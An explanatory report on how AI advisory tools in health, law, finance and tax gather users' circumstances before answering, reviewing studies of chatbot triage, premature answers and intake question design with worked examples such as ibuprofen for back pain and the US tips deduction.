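# How AI advisory tools gather information from users before answering, and what happens when it is incomplete or wrong

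## What an advisory tool needs to know before it answers

AI advisory tools are programs that people consult about health, law, money and tax. Most are now chatbots built on large language models, which read and write ordinary text. Good advice in these fields usually depends on the user's circumstances, so the tool has to learn some of them. *Intake* is everything a tool does to learn a user's situation before it gives advice. Doctors do this when they take a medical history, and tax preparers do it when they review a client's year.

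Suppose someone types "can I take ibuprofen for my back?" Most adults can, according to *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, patient guidance from the UK's National Health Service (NHS), though it recommends trying paracetamol first. The NHS's *Back pain* gives a pulled muscle as a common cause and notes that the pain often gets better on its own. A plain yes would therefore suit most people who ask, but it would be wrong for some, and the question doesn't show which. The NHS lists a range of conditions that can make the drug unsuitable, and GoodRx, an American company that publishes drug information, adds that people on blood thinners should avoid ibuprofen and related painkillers. The advice changes roughly as follows.

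| What the user has not mentioned | What the advice becomes |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Yes: one or two 200 mg tablets, up to three times a day, for no more than ten days |
| A stomach ulcer, now or in the past | Possibly unsuitable; check with a pharmacist or doctor |
| Naproxen or aspirin, already being taken | No, because the combination raises the risk of ulcers |
| A blood thinner | Avoid it |
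| Pregnancy | Avoid it unless a doctor or pharmacist advises it; paracetamol is usually the best choice |
| Feeling feverish or generally unwell | Get an urgent GP appointment or call the 111 helpline |
| Numbness around the genitals, or new difficulty urinating | Call 999 or go to an emergency department |

The user asked about ibuprofen, but the last two rows have little to do with it. The most important fact is about the back.

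A *decisive fact* is a fact about the user that would change the advice if it were different. The ulcer and the numbness are decisive here, but the user's choice of pharmacy is not. Which facts are decisive depends on the request. Someone who asks how much notice an employer must give does not need to mention an ulcer, but the answer depends on the country and often on how long the person has worked there. An *underspecified request* is a clear request that leaves out one or more decisive facts, and a *premature answer* is advice given while a decisive fact is still unknown. A premature answer can turn out to be correct, as the plain yes would for most people with a sore back, because the term refers only to what the tool knew when it answered.

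*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes these ideas. It treats a problem as a set of known and unknown variables, with rules that connect them to a target *Y*, the right answer. If *Y* has the same value in every situation consistent with the known facts, those facts already determine the answer; otherwise the problem is underspecified. A set *S* of unknown variables is *sufficient* if learning their values would determine *Y*, whatever those values were. The size of the smallest sufficient set, *k*, measures how much information is missing.

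This *k* describes the worst case, and a lucky reply can end the questioning sooner. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game about an animal that can swim and might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Telling all four apart takes three traits, which are gills, egg-laying and feathers. If the questions come in that order, the first is enough to identify the shark, but identifying the turtle takes all three. The same is true of back pain. One report of numbness around the genitals is enough to send the user to hospital, but a tool can safely give an unqualified yes to ibuprofen only after ruling out every exception. How many of the exceptions a tool should ask about is a separate question, which depends on how likely each one is and how much harm it would do.

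### Missing facts, unclear wording and wrong facts

A request is ambiguous if it has more than one possible meaning, and underspecified if its meaning is clear but it leaves out facts needed to answer it. Huang and colleagues study only underspecified requests. If the person with the sore back writes an hour later "can I take another one?", they might mean a second dose of ibuprofen or a second kind of painkiller. The NHS gives different advice for each. It says to leave at least four hours between doses of ibuprofen, and that someone taking ibuprofen can add paracetamol if needed but never naproxen or aspirin. The user knows which they meant and can easily clarify.

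Missing facts are harder to deal with, because users often don't know that they matter. *Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025) describes interviews that Google researchers held with 33 people about looking for health information online. Many struggled to put their concerns into words. One described the method as "throw all the words in there" and see what comes back. The researchers suggest that people without a clinical background may find it difficult to know which details are medically relevant. Users also can't supply some facts even if asked, such as a kidney condition that no doctor has diagnosed.

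Inaccurate input is a different problem from incomplete input. A *user-supplied error* is a false statement by the user, whether mistaken, misremembered, misunderstood or deliberate. For example, someone who takes a low-dose aspirin every morning may tell the tool "no other medicines" because they do not think supermarket aspirin counts. If they had said nothing about medicines, the tool could have detected the gap and asked. A tool that accepts the false answer has no reason to ask again. Asking more questions can fix incomplete input, but finding errors requires checking the answers by rewording the question, naming likely exceptions ("including aspirin?") or comparing the answer with another source.

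### The four moves

At each turn of a conversation an advisory tool can do one of four things: answer, ask, look the fact up, or refer.

Answering is quickest for the user, and the answer can be conditional, as in "yes, unless you have had an ulcer, are pregnant or take a blood thinner". Like the leaflet in a medicine packet, a conditional answer relies on the user to read the list, understand it and apply it honestly. This works well when the list is short and people know whether each item applies to them. It works less well for the numbness, because someone who asked about a painkiller may not expect a warning about the spine and may skim past it.

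When an advisory tool asks questions, it takes on the work of identifying what it needs to know, but answering requires time and patience from users. Schaekermann and Sayres found that users engaged less when questions were irrelevant, poorly worded or buried in long paragraphs.

Sometimes the tool can look up a fact instead of asking the user. A list of current prescriptions would show whether the user is prescribed blood thinners, and some chatbots can now connect to medical records. But the information they retrieve can be wrong. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announces one such connection, warns that a medication may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it.

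*Referral* means handing the case to a human professional instead of answering or asking more questions. One reason to refer is urgency. In the Associated Press report *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* (Perrone, 2026), the physician Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, and others advise people with symptoms such as chest pain, shortness of breath or a severe headache to skip the chatbot and seek care. Any further questions from a tool would delay that care. The other reason is that the tool has learned all it can about the case. For example, a person with a past ulcer and bad pain needs someone who can examine them, weigh the alternatives and take responsibility for the choice.

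A tool can answer and ask questions in the same turn. Schaekermann and Sayres's prototype, the Wayfinding AI, gives a "best-effort" answer at every turn, alongside up to three questions and a note that replying to them would improve the answer. Users get something useful straight away, but the first answer may still be premature by the definition above, and a user who leaves after reading it gets no other answer.

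### From fixed forms to language models

Before language models, the designers of advisory tools decided in advance what to ask and in what order. The simplest method is a fixed questionnaire, such as the form a new patient fills in at a clinic or the one a lawyer's office sends before a first meeting. Everyone gets the same questions in the same order, so if a clinic's form includes a question about blood thinners, every patient gets it. But people also have to read questions that cannot apply to them, and a worrying answer does not change the questions that follow.

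In a branching decision tree, each reply determines the next question. The back-pain checker on the website of NHFT, an NHS trust, works this way. One of its yes-or-no questions is whether the person has had numbness, tingling or loss of feeling around the genitals, inner thigh or buttocks since the pain began. Some replies lead to a page on cauda equina syndrome, a rare condition of the nerves at the base of the spine that can cause permanent damage, with an instruction to contact NHS 111 immediately. Clinical guidelines often have the same structure. Huang and colleagues built their medical test cases from guideline trees in which the branching points are symptoms, risk factors and test results, and the end points are diagnoses, treatments or decisions about where to send the patient. The order of the questions also reflects medical knowledge, because earlier findings determine which later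 ones are relevant, but a tree has no branch for situations its designers did not foresee.

Older symptom checkers, the websites and apps that came before chatbots, usually started from a symptom or body part that the user picked from a menu. Users could report only what the menus contained. Some checkers then followed a decision tree. Others stored a table of conditions and their typical symptoms, and after each reply a scoring rule picked the stored question that would best separate the remaining conditions. The table and scoring rule fixed the next question for any given set of replies, so the developers had determined every sequence of questions in advance without writing each one out.

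With language models, users can write whatever they like, and a single sentence may contain several facts that could change the answer. "My back went when I picked the baby up to feed her" gives a cause and a hint that the writer may be breastfeeding, in which case the NHS prefers paracetamol. The model can also write its own questions to fit what the user has just said. But unless developers add a list of required questions, nothing now ensures that the model asks about everything it needs to know, or asks anything at all. Schaekermann and Sayres wrote in 2025 that many AI tools acted as passive "question-answerers", giving one comprehensive reply to the first query. Wachter told the Associated Press in 2026 that the tools would get really good when they became "a little bit more doctor-ish" in their back-and-forth with patients. In July 2026, OpenAI said that asking for missing context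 was one of the skills it was training its health models to improve.

Intake is also harder to judge when a language model writes its own questions. In most of their tests, Huang and colleagues give the model a fixed menu of variables, so they can compute exactly which ones are needed. They also test it on Twenty Questions, where it writes its own questions and they cannot define the smallest sufficient set beforehand. An auditor can check a questionnaire for missing items by reading it, but has to run conversations with a language model to see which questions it generates.

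### Who uses these tools, and for what

Health is the best-documented use. In June 2026, 34% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Both answers depend heavily on facts about the person. When Pew asked more narrowly about getting "medical advice" in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), only 20% said yes. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

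OpenAI's own counts are worldwide. Its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about health care, and that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, asked about it each week. By July, the company's figure for people asking health-related questions was more than 300 million a week, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of "health".

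Shares in law and finance are smaller. JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in the UK around the turn of the year. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 16.3% of those had used a chatbot for help with it. They asked about faulty goods, tenancy deposits, evictions and dismissals, and many wanted a letter drafted. Only 6% of these chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, so most had another source that could catch what the tool missed. But they were less likely than other people with disputes to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

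*The Mills Review*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, draws on an April 2026 survey of 5,026 consumers. Among those who did any personal finance task, 16% used AI for help. The share was 20% among people reviewing investments and 17% among those managing debt, but 7% for bills and subscriptions, so use was higher for more complicated decisions. In the United States, 18% of adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools for it, Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, published by the polling company Gallup.

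Use is growing fastest in tax. ChatGPT received about four times as many tax queries in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to OpenAI figures reported by Government Technology (2026). Bipartisan Policy Center's *Survey of U.S. Taxpayers Who Have Filed* (2026) found that 19% of 1,200 filers had used AI to help prepare their return, 11% for the first time. The most common use was asking about rules and deductions. Among filers who earned tips or overtime, which new federal deductions cover, 39% had used AI, compared with 9% of everyone else. Filers with tips or overtime are younger, which explains part of the gap, but they also had a new rule to apply to their pay.

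Advisory tools rely on users to share information about themselves, and many users are wary of doing so. Pew Research Center found that 29% of Americans who use chatbots for health were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, while 26% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. In the FCA's survey, 71% of AI users trusted AI to give useful guidance, but only 21% trusted it to handle personal information responsibly.

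## What incomplete information does to the advice

Whether users withhold a fact or don't realise it matters, the tool has to advise on a partial account. Researchers have measured the effect on the advice mainly in health, where doctors can decide the right advice in advance.

### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study at the University of Oxford, tested this by asking 1,298 people in the UK to imagine they had a health problem at home and decide what to do about it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed on the surface of the brain), and revised them until all three agreed on the right level of care, on a five-level scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions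 each scenario might point to, and their combined lists became the answer key. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. Participants in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses. In each response, the participant chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. A response counted as correct on conditions if at least one of them matched the answer key.

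The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same two questions directly. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in identifying the right level of care. About 43% of all responses to that question were right, compared with 20% for blind guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

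### Two places where the right answer dropped out

The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% can be split into two parts because Bean and colleagues also checked how often the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversation.

| Model | Relevant condition named when the model had the full scenario | Mentioned by the model in conversation with a user | Named in the user's final answer |
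|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Between the full scenario and the conversation, scores fell by 29 percentage points for GPT-4o, 32 for Llama 3 and 18 for Command R+. Between the conversation and the final answer, they fell by at least another 31, 32 and 39 points, respectively. These are minimum losses because 34.5% is an upper limit on the final-answer score for all three groups.

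Only the loss of information before it reached the chatbot is a failure of intake. The later loss occurred when users failed to pick out a relevant condition the chatbot had already mentioned. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were barely more accurate than the chatbots' suggestions. Better intake questions might indirectly help users choose by letting a chatbot offer a shorter, more accurate list, but the study did not test that.

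Later work does not always distinguish the two. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, attributes the Oxford drop largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from laypeople. The figures above support that explanation for at most half of the drop, and for less than a third with Command R+.

Missing facts don't explain all of the intake loss either. When the researchers tested a model alone, they asked it directly for relevant conditions. Several users instead asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also misinterpreted some messages. In two conversations, the chatbot focused on a term that was not central to the case ("Saudi Arabia" in one, "pre-eclampsia" in the other). In two more, it made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details.

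Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked and sometimes unprompted, and the other nine did not. Thirty transcripts are too few for a reliable rate, but they fit the explanation in University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that participants often didn't know what information the model needed. One participant, however, seems to have withheld information deliberately, to check the chatbot's suggestions against it.

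The missing or altered detail can be very small. Two participants with the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario sent very similar messages, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reprints the message that got the right answer, in which the user wrote that the worst headache they had ever had "came on suddenly", with a stiff neck and a dislike of light. The project page for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* lists "suddenly" among the words that changed the models' answers dramatically. How quickly a headache began is decisive, and a doctor would ask about it if the patient didn't say.

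### Simulated users did better than real ones

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with *simulated users*, language models that play the person seeking advice. GPT-4o played every patient and held 300 conversations with the three models. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the real participants' rates.

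The simulated patients were also far more uniform than people. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten runs chose the right level of care or all ten got it wrong. Across scenarios, their scores on the level of care only weakly predicted the human scores, and their scores on conditions did not predict them at all. The set-up may partly explain these differences. The simulated patient had the whole scenario in its instructions and was told not to invent symptoms, and a language model is unlikely to overlook a symptom in front of it the way a hurried person does.

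Exam scores were also a poor predictor of how well people did when using the models. The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

### The same case, with and without the missing facts

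In an appendix, Huang and colleagues describe a test with no user, which separates the effect of missing facts from other problems in a conversation more cleanly than a study with human participants can. They gave Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, medical multiple-choice questions from MediQ, a dataset that supplies each case in a short opening version and a full one. The model had to choose an option and could not ask questions.

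On the MedQA test cases, the model chose the right answer 58% of the time from the opening information and 86% of the time from the full description. The figures were 60% and 88% on a second set of MedQA cases, and 69% and 91% on CRAFT-MD, a set of diagnostic cases. With the question, options and model held fixed, incomplete information lowered its accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. That is about the size of the intake loss in the Oxford study, though the two studies measured different things.

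The 58% also needs explaining, since every one of those answers was premature. The answer options narrow the possibilities, and a model can often guess the rest from what is usual. Huang and colleagues write that a model can fill in presumed values for facts it never asked about and answer confidently on that basis. The user sees the same confident reply whether the model was given the facts or assumed them. An omission also leaves nothing in the text to notice, unlike an ambiguous request, which contains its competing meanings.

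With back pain, such guessing would produce good advice for someone with a pulled muscle but not for someone with numbness. An average such as 58% doesn't measure how serious the remaining errors are.

### Complete information is not enough

Even when given the full scenario, the models in the Oxford study chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases on average (64.7% for GPT-4o, 55.5% for Command R+ and 48.8% for Llama 3). People using the models chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases. Most of the shortfall from perfect accuracy was therefore present before any user was involved, and a perfect interview would have left much of it.

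A test of a newer product points the same way. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of 30 scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. Each version had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race or sex, added an obstacle to getting care, or included a remark from a friend or relative. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

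In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. For 83 of 128 mild cases, it recommended seeing a doctor when the patient could have stayed at home.

The emergency figure comes from only 64 responses to four case descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people short of insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot did not under-triage the patient in any of 128 responses. It had trouble with conditions that are dangerous because of how they are likely to progress. In one asthma response, it described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing and then explained the sign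 away. Asking more questions would not have corrected this error, because the chatbot already had the decisive fact and gave it too little weight.

Adding the findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, with the largest gain in the mild cases. For a young man with a sore throat, the chatbot recommended home care in all 16 variants when given his negative strep test and normal white cell count, but sent him to a doctor in 13 of the 16 without those results. The findings did not help in the emergencies, where under-triage was 56.2% with them and 46.9% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

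Extra facts could also do harm. When a 27-year-old reported suicidal thoughts, all 16 responses based on symptoms alone included a banner pointing to a crisis line. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide, none of the 16 responses included it. Remarks from friends or family had a milder effect. In borderline cases, they raised the share of responses with a changed triage level from 3.3% to 13.3%.

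### How far the triage test depended on its rules

The prompt in this test told the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask clarifying questions, so when a case was incomplete, the test measured premature answers by design. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 case descriptions through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the format.

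On the four emergency descriptions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage recommended prompt care, usually the same day, with instructions for when to go to the emergency department. The judges, which were also language models, had to assign each of these plans to one of the four levels.

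Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% included at least one question for the patient. In the ketoacidosis case, with laboratory values, all 12 answers sent the patient to the emergency department. With symptoms alone, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to emergency if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The test ended before anyone could supply those readings.

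This weakens the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies. When the four descriptions had no added remarks or obstacles, ChatGPT Health was wrong on one. A doctor who reviewed a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues also disagreed with the original verdict that the asthma patient needed the emergency department at once. However, the replication did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and the models may have given different advice in different formats, so scoring may not explain the whole gap.

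Missing findings still lowered accuracy for these newer models. In free text, they were right on 84.7% of the cases with findings and 72.6% of those with symptoms only. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because the answer key expected the same level of care even after the researchers had removed the evidence for it.

Under-triage has continued in later models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. The cases differ from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

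### Newer studies with real users

Bean and colleagues collected the Oxford data between August and October 2024, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would do better. A stronger model might ask users for missing information, or it might only widen the gap between how well it performs alone and how well people do with its help.

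Breda and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether asking users questions helps. Between June 2025 and April 2026, they randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States to one of five versions of a chatbot that listed possible diagnoses after users described their own symptoms. The basic version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list. Two of these asked standard medical-history questions, and two asked questions the model chose.

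All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the basic one, by 27.57% on average. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's first five diagnoses included the one the participant had received from a clinician, or one close enough to satisfy the reviewing doctors. The versions with standard questions reached 77.5% and those with free questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. All five versions used the same model, so the gain came from the information users gave during the conversation.

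This study tests intake more directly than the Oxford study and is in one respect more realistic, because the participants had the symptoms they described. Its measure of accuracy is weaker. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a clinician, doctors reviewed 517 of those cases, and some of the reported diagnoses may have been wrong or out of date. Fitbit users are not typical patients, although the chatbot did almost as well on a separate sample of 1,509 people from a general survey panel (72.6%, compared with 77.7% for the Fitbit users). The model tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is no longer current.

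Breda and colleagues also had doctors write their own lists of diagnoses from the same transcripts. The chatbot's lists were more accurate, though the doctors were at a disadvantage because they could not ask the patient anything. The chatbot's advantage was clearest where the doctors felt unsure of their own lists. The researchers suggest the model may have relied partly on how common each illness is. If so, some of its success with sparse conversations came from the kind of guessing that raised Qwen's score on partial cases.

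However, the study covers only the part of the Oxford experiment in which information reaches the model and the chatbot produces its list, not whether users recognise the right suggestion and act on it. A Google clinic study does not fill that gap. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors at one hospital monitored every conversation. None met the study's safety criteria for a halt, but the doctors stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot left patients better informed. No one appears to have repeated the whole Oxford design, with a control group and users' final decisions, on models from late 2026 and published the results.

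## Listing the facts the advice depends on

Participants in the Oxford study often didn't know which details the chatbot needed. A designer can work out most of these details in advance, because they are usually in the source of the advice, such as a clinical guideline, a statute or an organisation's eligibility rules.

The designer first lists every outcome the tool might recommend, then reads the source and marks each condition that moves a person from one outcome to another. Words such as "if", "unless", "except", "at least" and "before" often signal these conditions. Only the marked conditions go on the list of facts to learn. To check an item, the designer can write two cases that differ only in that fact. If both cases call for the same advice, and still do when the other details change, the designer can remove the fact from the list.

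Facts that signal danger go at the top of the list, even if they are rare. The tool should ask the person with the sore back about numbness around the genitals before asking about the ulcer, because some users leave partway through and because a yes to the numbness question makes every later question irrelevant. How far down the list the tool should go depends on the value of information, which is how much an answer would improve the expected outcome.

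A list drawn from a single source can omit the worst case. For example, a list drawn only from guidance on ibuprofen would omit the numbness. The designer therefore has to read about both what the user asked for and the problem behind the request.

### An example from tax

Section 224 of the US tax code lets some workers deduct tips from their taxable income for 2025 to 2028. Suppose a waiter asks a tool whether she has to pay income tax on her tips. She may be able to deduct all of them, some of them or none. The list below gives the conditions that determine which, in a sensible order for asking.

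| Condition in the statute | What to ask | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| A married worker must file a joint return | Are you married, and if so will you file jointly? | No deduction on a separate return |
| The worker needs a Social Security number valid for employment | Do you have one? | No deduction without it |
| The occupation customarily received tips by the end of 2024 | What job did the tips come from? | No deduction for other occupations |
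| The customer paid voluntarily and chose the amount | Does any of the money come from a charge added to the bill automatically? | That part doesn't count |
| The deduction has a ceiling of $25,000 | How much did you receive in tips? | Tips above the ceiling stay taxable |
| The deduction shrinks above an income of $150,000, or $300,000 on a joint return | Is your income above that figure? | The deduction falls by $100 for each $1,000 over |

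Say the waiter received $18,000, including $3,000 from a service charge that the restaurant adds to the bills of large groups. Subtracting the service charge leaves $15,000. If she and her husband file jointly with an income of $310,000, they are $10,000 over the limit, so the deduction falls by $1,000 to $14,000. If she files separately, the deduction is zero.

Filing status comes first because a wrong assumption about it costs the worker her whole deduction, and she can still change it if the tool asks before she files. The service charge needs its own question because she may never mention it. The money reaches her along with her tips, and she probably thinks of it as a tip. Income can come last because few tipped workers earn enough for it to matter.

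### The Missouri legal-aid tool

Every condition in the tips rule has a fairly definite test, but many eligibility rules are looser. An American legal-aid programme, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes, has formal requirements such as income and citizenship, and its own priorities for which problems to take on. Those priorities can change weekly as grants end and staff leave, and they include terms such as the "severity" of a repair problem, which nobody can reduce to a number.

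In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) describe a tool they built with four legal-aid programmes for tenants in Missouri, where applicants could wait hours in a telephone queue before learning whether they qualified. It was an early attempt to handle both kinds of rule. The tool checked location and the statutory requirements with hand-coded rules. It then asked tenants to describe the problem in their own words and passed the description to a language model, GPT-4-turbo, along with the local programme's priorities exactly as its staff had written them. The model classified the tenant as qualified, not qualified, or needing to give more information, and could generate up to ten follow-up questions. A typical session took about five minutes.

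Steenhuis and Westermann tested eight models' first replies on 16 scenarios under the rules of three programmes, which made 48 pairs. From their own reading of the rules, they judged that the correct reply was acceptance in 18 pairs, denial in 25 and a question in 5. They scored each model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong verdicts and missed ones. GPT-4-turbo scored highest, at .82, and the others scored between .56 and .69. The researchers attribute much of that lead to having refined the instructions on GPT-4-turbo.

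In 384 replies from the eight models, the most common error was asking an unnecessary question (83 cases). The models wrongly accepted 49 applicants and wrongly denied only 3, partly because the researchers had written the instructions mainly to avoid turning away people who qualified. That choice was reasonable, because an unnecessary question takes a tenant a few seconds, while a wrong denial may stop someone facing eviction from calling at all. Wrong acceptances also do some harm, since those tenants wait in the queue for help they don't qualify for.

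Some mistakes involved the kind of condition a designer would mark. One programme took disputes over a security deposit only if the claim was worth more than $300, and GPT-4-turbo missed the threshold. It also failed to connect a support animal with disability discrimination. But its answers twice exposed errors in the researchers' answer key. In one case, it correctly treated a Kansas City programme as open to tenants at risk of eviction even before a court case had begun.

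Only five pairs called for a question, too few to show much about how well the models ask. Steenhuis and Westermann therefore wrote 11 more scenarios and played a tenant who gave out facts a little at a time. A managing attorney at one of the programmes reviewed the transcripts. The attorney marked the overall result correct in 73% of them and gave full marks for satisfaction, but found that useful follow-up questions were missing in 63%.

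The models asked too much in one test and too little in the other. The researchers suspect that part of the reason is that the attorney wanted enough detail to decide whether to represent the tenant. They had designed the tool to judge only whether the tenant met the minimum standard and should go on to a full intake. A fact can be decisive for representation but not for eligibility, so a designer has to settle which decision the list is for before writing it.

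### Later versions and the facts they missed

According to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Can LLMs help streamline legal aid intake?*, by April 2025 the Missouri tool had been live for about six weeks as an optional self-check, costing around 5 cents a use. It gave tenants a prediction, but they could call regardless of the result. Some legal-aid providers wanted it to gather more facts so they wouldn't have to phone applicants back. The team considered adding prepared question trees for common problems and letting the model write questions for the rest.

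Steenhuis has since tested follow-up questions in a different tool, FETCH, which the Oregon State Bar uses to match people with the right kind of lawyer. For *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026), he and a colleague prepared 200 cases, each split into an opening message and a hidden fact that should change the category of lawyer. In one, a person asks how to separate from a partner, and the hidden fact is that the partner has cut off the person's access to their bank account, which should move the case from ordinary divorce to domestic violence. These pairs resemble the designer's check described above, in which only one fact differs.

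In 69% of the cases, FETCH asked a question that would have drawn out the hidden fact. That rate varied widely between areas of law. Once given the answers, FETCH corrected 18 wrong classifications and changed 4 correct ones to wrong ones.

| Distinction that depended on the hidden fact | Cases where a question reached it | Right category afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving charge or driving-licence matter | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
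| Injury at work or elsewhere | 19 of 20 | 5 of 19 |
| Criminal case or restraining order | 19 of 20 | 3 of 19 |
| Employment dispute or state-agency hearing | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| Ordinary family case or domestic violence | 2 of 20 | 2 of 2 |

Domestic violence is the most dangerous fact in the table, and FETCH almost never asked about it. Nothing in the opening messages pointed to abuse, so questions generated to fit those messages were unlikely to cover it. Steenhuis and Harvey note that specialists recommend screening for violence in all family-law intake, but nobody had programmed that rule into FETCH. They suggest dedicated screening questions for areas where applicants may be reluctant to disclose something or not realise it matters. This is a strong argument for writing questions about dangers such as violence by hand, even in a tool that generates the others.

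In the injury cases, by contrast, FETCH usually asked the right question, but when the answer showed that the person was a contractor or off the clock, it often kept the case under workers' compensation. A designer's list of facts should therefore also record what each fact changes, as the last column of the tips table does.

No applicants took part in this test. A language model judged whether the hidden fact would answer the question, so the 69% doesn't measure how many people would disclose abuse if asked. The result also depended on a fairly strong model. The researchers had switched to GPT-5 for writing questions after cheaper models gave disappointing results.

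Other legal projects differ in whether a questionnaire or the model determines which facts to collect. *In With the Old* (2026) keeps a detailed hand-built questionnaire, which determines what the user has to supply, and proposes a help button on the hard pages that would open a chat to guide the user through writing a statement of facts. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation over several turns, instructs the model to interview the client thoroughly and extract the key facts, but leaves it to work out which facts those are.

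### What financial advisers must find out

The law specifies many of the facts that investment advice depends on. Article 25(2) of the EU directive MiFID II, as published by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), requires a firm giving advice to "obtain the necessary information" about the client's knowledge and experience of the type of product, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses), and investment objectives (including risk tolerance). The firm may then recommend only what is suitable for that client.

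A more detailed EU regulation specifies what each heading covers, and Britain kept its text after leaving the EU. Under Article 54 of the UK version, as it stood in September 2025 on the government's legislation website (*Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*), information on finances covers income, assets and regular commitments, and information on objectives covers how long the client wants to hold the investment and for what purpose. Both lists apply "where relevant", and the firm decides how much to collect based on the service it offers. It needs enough to understand "the essential facts about the client", so someone still has to judge which facts are essential.

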